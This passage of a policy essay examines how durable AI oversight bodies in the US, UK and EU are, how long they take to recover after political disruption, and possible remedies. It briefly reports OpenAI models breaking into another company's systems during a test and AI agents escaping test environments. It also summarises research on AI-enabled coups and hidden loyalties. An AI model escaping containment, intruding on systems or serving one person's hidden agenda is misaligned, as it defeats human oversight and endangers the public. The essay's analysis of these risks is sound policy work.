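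Only the executive order is completely gone, and it lasted less than 15 months. It had directed the government to make companies report their largest training runs, and no federal law replaced that requirement.

The US institute is harder to classify. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". It remains in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and still tests models. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the 2025 change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. The institute has survived under Lewis's rule, which counts an agency as terminated only if its name, location and functions all change,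 but it has ended twice in three years if a new name alone counts as a termination.

The institute's mandate has changed, though. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its present tasks as focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, assessing foreign systems, and protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Britain's institute also moved towards security risks in 2025, under the same government that had run it since the previous summer, so a narrower mandate does not by itself show political hostility.

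The American centre's capacity has suffered more than its legal status. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of being hired. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. NIST's head has since also served as acting director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, adds that the centre has stopped publishing its research. It also reports, based on two anonymous former officials, that the centre was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The story puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. IFP, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, gives an operating budget of $15 million, which is still small.

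The AI Office has more than 125 staff in six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) found that 36 of them worked in the unit using the new powers over frontier models. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people for that supervision by 2030. The Office started quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, was less impressed, because the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems during a test.

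The EU AI Act's high-risk rules have been delayed but remain in the Act. According to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, the amendment keeps the Act's basic approach and mainly changes deadlines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it also adds new bans and widens the AI Office's role. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025 and it took effect on 27 July 2026, so a statute shared by 27 countries can change within nine months when enough governments want it to.

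None of these bodies has been abolished, but that is weak evidence that they are safe. The American, British and European bodies have existed for a combined total of about nine years. At the average American closure rate of 3.9% a year, we would expect 0.35 closures in that time, and a 70% chance of none. The American centre has already been through the combination that Lewis found most dangerous, a hostile party in control of both the presidency and Congress. From January it will have a divided government, which should lower the risk. But it turns five in late 2028, about the age at which Carpenter and Lewis found that closures peak, and a new president takes office a few weeks later.

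### Recovery times and AI timelines

How much this matters depends partly on when AI becomes powerful enough that these institutions are needed most. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates for a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

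The two forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest, because AI could replace AI researchers years before it matches top professionals in every desk job. They also rest on different evidence, since the panel answered in April and May, before the sharp acceleration that Amodei dates to around this summer. The November forecast deserves more weight for the near term, but it is volatile. A few months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecaster gave only a 50% chance before 2029.

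Recoveries from political disruption, and new laws, have taken the following times.

| Process | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Hungary passes its main constitutional repairs with a two-thirds majority | Nine weeks after the new prime minister took office |
| Argentina's INDEC regains its credibility | Eleven months after the change of government, almost ten years after the purge |
| Poland's government tries to restore an undisputed constitutional court | Nearly three years, unfinished |
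| The EU AI Act goes from proposal to enforcement powers over frontier models | Five years and three months |
| An average V-Dem turnaround goes from the end of the decline to the end of the recovery | About six years |
| Britain's aid ministry regains its independence | Four years the first time, 18 the second |

Only repairs as fast as Hungary's and INDEC's would be finished by the end of 2027, and both of those needed a change of government first. The next scheduled change of American president is in January 2029. If the 2027 forecast is right, a body that the government breaks now is unlikely to recover in time, so the institutions that matter are the ones already working. If the 2050 forecast is right, the United States will hold six presidential elections before then, and an agency could be broken and rebuilt more than once. In the worked example of a purged statistics office, the chance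 that the function is back is 3% after one year and about 27% after 23 years.

The mismatch also appears over weeks and months. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on future models, and it postponed its next training run from November to January to improve security. The American testing centre has had no permanent director since July. Scholars of public administration would regard a five-month vacancy as minor, but it is longer than Anthropic's delay. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares legislatures to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello.

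Planners can prepare both for powerful AI coming early, when protecting existing institutions is worth most, and for it coming late, when making them easy to rebuild is worth most. The proposed remedies differ in which of these goals they serve.

### Writing the agency into law

Trump could revoke the 2023 executive order with a signature, so reformers usually recommend a statute. CAISI, the American AI testing centre, has no statute of its own. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that a statute would protect the centre from a hostile administration and help it recruit. A Senate bill would create the centre by law, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), and a bipartisan House draft would authorise its funding for three years.

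Lewis estimated that a basis in statute lengthens an agency's typical life by about 60%. Applied very roughly to the average hazard, this estimate lowers the chance of closure within five years from 18% to 11%. That is a gain, but the centre lost its leaders and stopped publishing while remaining legally intact. USAID's statute did not protect its staff's jobs, and the Office of Technology Assessment has remained authorised by law but unfunded since 1995.

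A statute would do more if it named specific duties. The US education department decided in 2025 that 20 people could meet its research institute's legal obligations, then began rehiring when they could not. A law requiring the AI centre to publish its test results within a set time would create a similar minimum, and outsiders could see a breach. The Senate bill mostly sets up voluntary activities, which a government can neglect without breaking any law. Funding matters as much as legal duties. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors legislation on the centre, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, ten times its present allocation.

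Getting a federal statute may mean giving up some state laws. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance consultancy, reports that the House draft, released in June, would also override some state AI rules, and that this part faces sustained opposition. A statute is also based on what lawmakers understand when they write it. If AI companies later change how they develop models, an agency may have to wait years for Congress to update its detailed mandate.

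### Spreading the work across jurisdictions

Several regulators are harder to disable than one, unless a single event can disable them all. Suppose California, New York and Illinois each have a 70% chance of still having a working AI regulator in five years. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 97%. But one act of Congress could override all three states' AI laws, and if there is a 20% chance of that, the figure falls to 78%. All three states also have Democratic governors and legislatures, so political changes will tend to affect them together.

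The EU is a better backup because Congress cannot repeal EU law. The AI Office can obtain documents from American companies that sell in Europe, whoever is president. However, it cannot stop a training run in California, and Amodei's proposal focuses most on training and internal use. The office is also not fully independent of Washington, since the American centre's official tasks include resisting foreign regulation.

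Companies bear part of the cost, because they would have to satisfy different definitions and deadlines for the same incident. They may reasonably ask for a single national rule. Small differences, such as a 72-hour deadline in one place and a 15-day deadline in another, are cheap to handle. Conflicting orders about whether a model may be released would be a much more serious problem, but no two of these jurisdictions have issued any yet.

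### Testing outside government

Organisations outside the state can keep testing AI systems when an agency stops, much as Cavallo's price index tracked inflation in Argentina. Most of them now depend on the companies whose systems they test. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from testers they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit testers, fund them and protect their independence.

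Outside testers can examine any model on public sale, but they need a company's consent to see one before release. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and a September accord at the White House encouraged other companies to do the same. The accord has no penalties or timeline, and Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign it, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Such access is a norm that lasts only while each company expects its rivals to keep it. Amodei accepts this, writing that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

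Governments can also put pressure on outside testers. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Regulators have a legitimate interest in those escapes, and nobody has shown that the investigation is retaliation. But Andrew Ferguson, who runs the Commission, is also one of the four leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so he both coordinates AI policy and can demand documents from its independent critics. Amodei's licensing scheme would make testers more vulnerable to this pressure, because the government could withdraw their licences. A law could reduce the risk by giving licensing decisions to a board with members from both parties, a feature Lewis found in other agencies that lasted longer, or by accepting testers that another country has approved.

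### Keeping what a restart would need

The cheapest remedy is to keep good records. An agency can document how it ran each test, which versions of a model it examined and why it changed its methods, and give copies to another institution. These records would help new staff learn faster but cannot fully replace experience, so an agency could also keep a list of former staff who are willing to return, and keep their security clearances up to date where the law allows.

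Secrecy is the main difficulty. Tests for help with biological weapons may themselves contain dangerous information, and a leaked test loses its value once developers can train on the answers. Copies would have to go to a trusted body, such as a partner institute abroad. Britain, Japan, the EU and the United States already work on shared methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as Christoph notes. By contrast, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by mid-September.

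Records also go out of date. A price statistician could restart a 2006 method in 2016 and get useful figures, but a test that challenged the best models of 2026 may be useless for assessing those of 2029. A centre that reopens after three years would mostly recover its knowledge of how to design tests, its contacts and its legal templates. These would still be useful, but records help more if AI advances slowly than if it advances quickly.

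### When change is a legitimate correction

Some changes to AI rules are legitimate and should not be counted as damage. Trump campaigned in 2024 on revoking Biden's AI order and won. Elected governments and the European Parliament agreed to the EU's delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Voters who think AI rules are too strict or aimed at the wrong risks are entitled to elect a government that changes them. A law designed to resist every future majority would also entrench its own mistakes, as critics say Fidesz's two-thirds laws do in Hungary.

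This objection is strong against measures that lock in a particular policy. It is weaker against measures that protect information, because voters need to know how dangerous models are before they can choose between strict and lenient rules. Moving the high-risk deadlines left the public able to judge the decision, whereas stopping publication of the American centre's test results did not. The complaint about this is not partisan, since Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House in June asking for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Some results may be too sensitive to publish, but that would justify withholding only those results.

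A planner could use this distinction to decide what to protect. Ordinary majorities could still set thresholds, deadlines and penalties, while a statute with stronger safeguards covers the duties to test and report. Amodei's proposed power to block models falls between the two. It is a policy choice, but a government could use it against companies it dislikes, so it needs the defined procedure he asks for and courts that can enforce that procedure.

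### Whether AI would speed up repairs

Past recovery rates come from a time when people did all the work. Capable AI agents could help a new government read a purged agency's archives, rewrite its software and run its tests, and they would not need ten years to gain experience. In the worked example, assuming that skills will certainly recover raises the five-year estimate from 12% to about 20%, and the highest possible estimate from 30% to 50%.

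AI agents can do little about the two political steps in recovery, since they cannot make a hostile government lose an election or persuade a Polish president to sign a bill. They may speed up the drafting of laws, but Poland's government finished drafting in less than three months and has been stuck for more than two years since. Agents also work best on tasks that somebody has written down, so an agency that kept no records would benefit less.

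AI regulators also face a conflict of interest. The most capable agents come from the companies that the agency supervises, and an office that used a company's model to test that company's next model would have to trust the company it was checking. Using models from several developers and keeping enough human experts to check samples of the work would reduce this problem. Cheap AI labour could also encourage purges. A government that believes software can do the job has less reason to keep the officials who know how to do it, and it may find out that it was wrong only after they have left.

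### Rule without officials

More seriously, AI could remove one of the main reasons broken institutions have recovered. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and civil servants, who could refuse, and that advanced AI could do much of these people's work. The paper warns that leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally, that somebody could build hidden loyalties into widely used systems, and that a small group could get exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

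Many past recoveries depended on governments needing experienced people. Egypt's officers kept some of the old elite for their competence. West Germany took back officials who knew the law. American agencies rehired staff within months in 2025 because services were failing. If AI systems could keep services running, rulers would not face the same pressure, and a purge could be permanent. Elections would also be less of a safeguard if the police and the electoral authorities relied on systems that obeyed one person.

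The past rates therefore do not cover such a regime. If a planner thinks that one in five future breakdowns will be of this kind and that none of them will reverse, any historical recovery rate should fall by a fifth, so V-Dem's 48% would become about 38%. The one in five is only an illustration, since no country has had such a breakdown and nobody can estimate its frequency from data.

The danger may be smaller than the argument implies. A ruler would still need people who can refuse orders, unless robots replaced soldiers and police as well as clerks. Engineers and data centre staff would have power over a government that depended on them. Opponents, courts and journalists would have AI too, unless one group had a monopoly on the best systems. But these obstacles may weaken as the technology improves, and they depend on how companies and governments distribute it in the meantime.

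Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers prohibit their systems from helping with coups, check them for hidden loyalties and give several parties access to powerful capabilities. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan could do some of the checking. But if they report only to the executive branch, nobody would be in a position to notice a system loyal to the president. Evaluators who also report to Congress, a court or an institute in another country would be harder to silence, but more people would know the companies' secrets.
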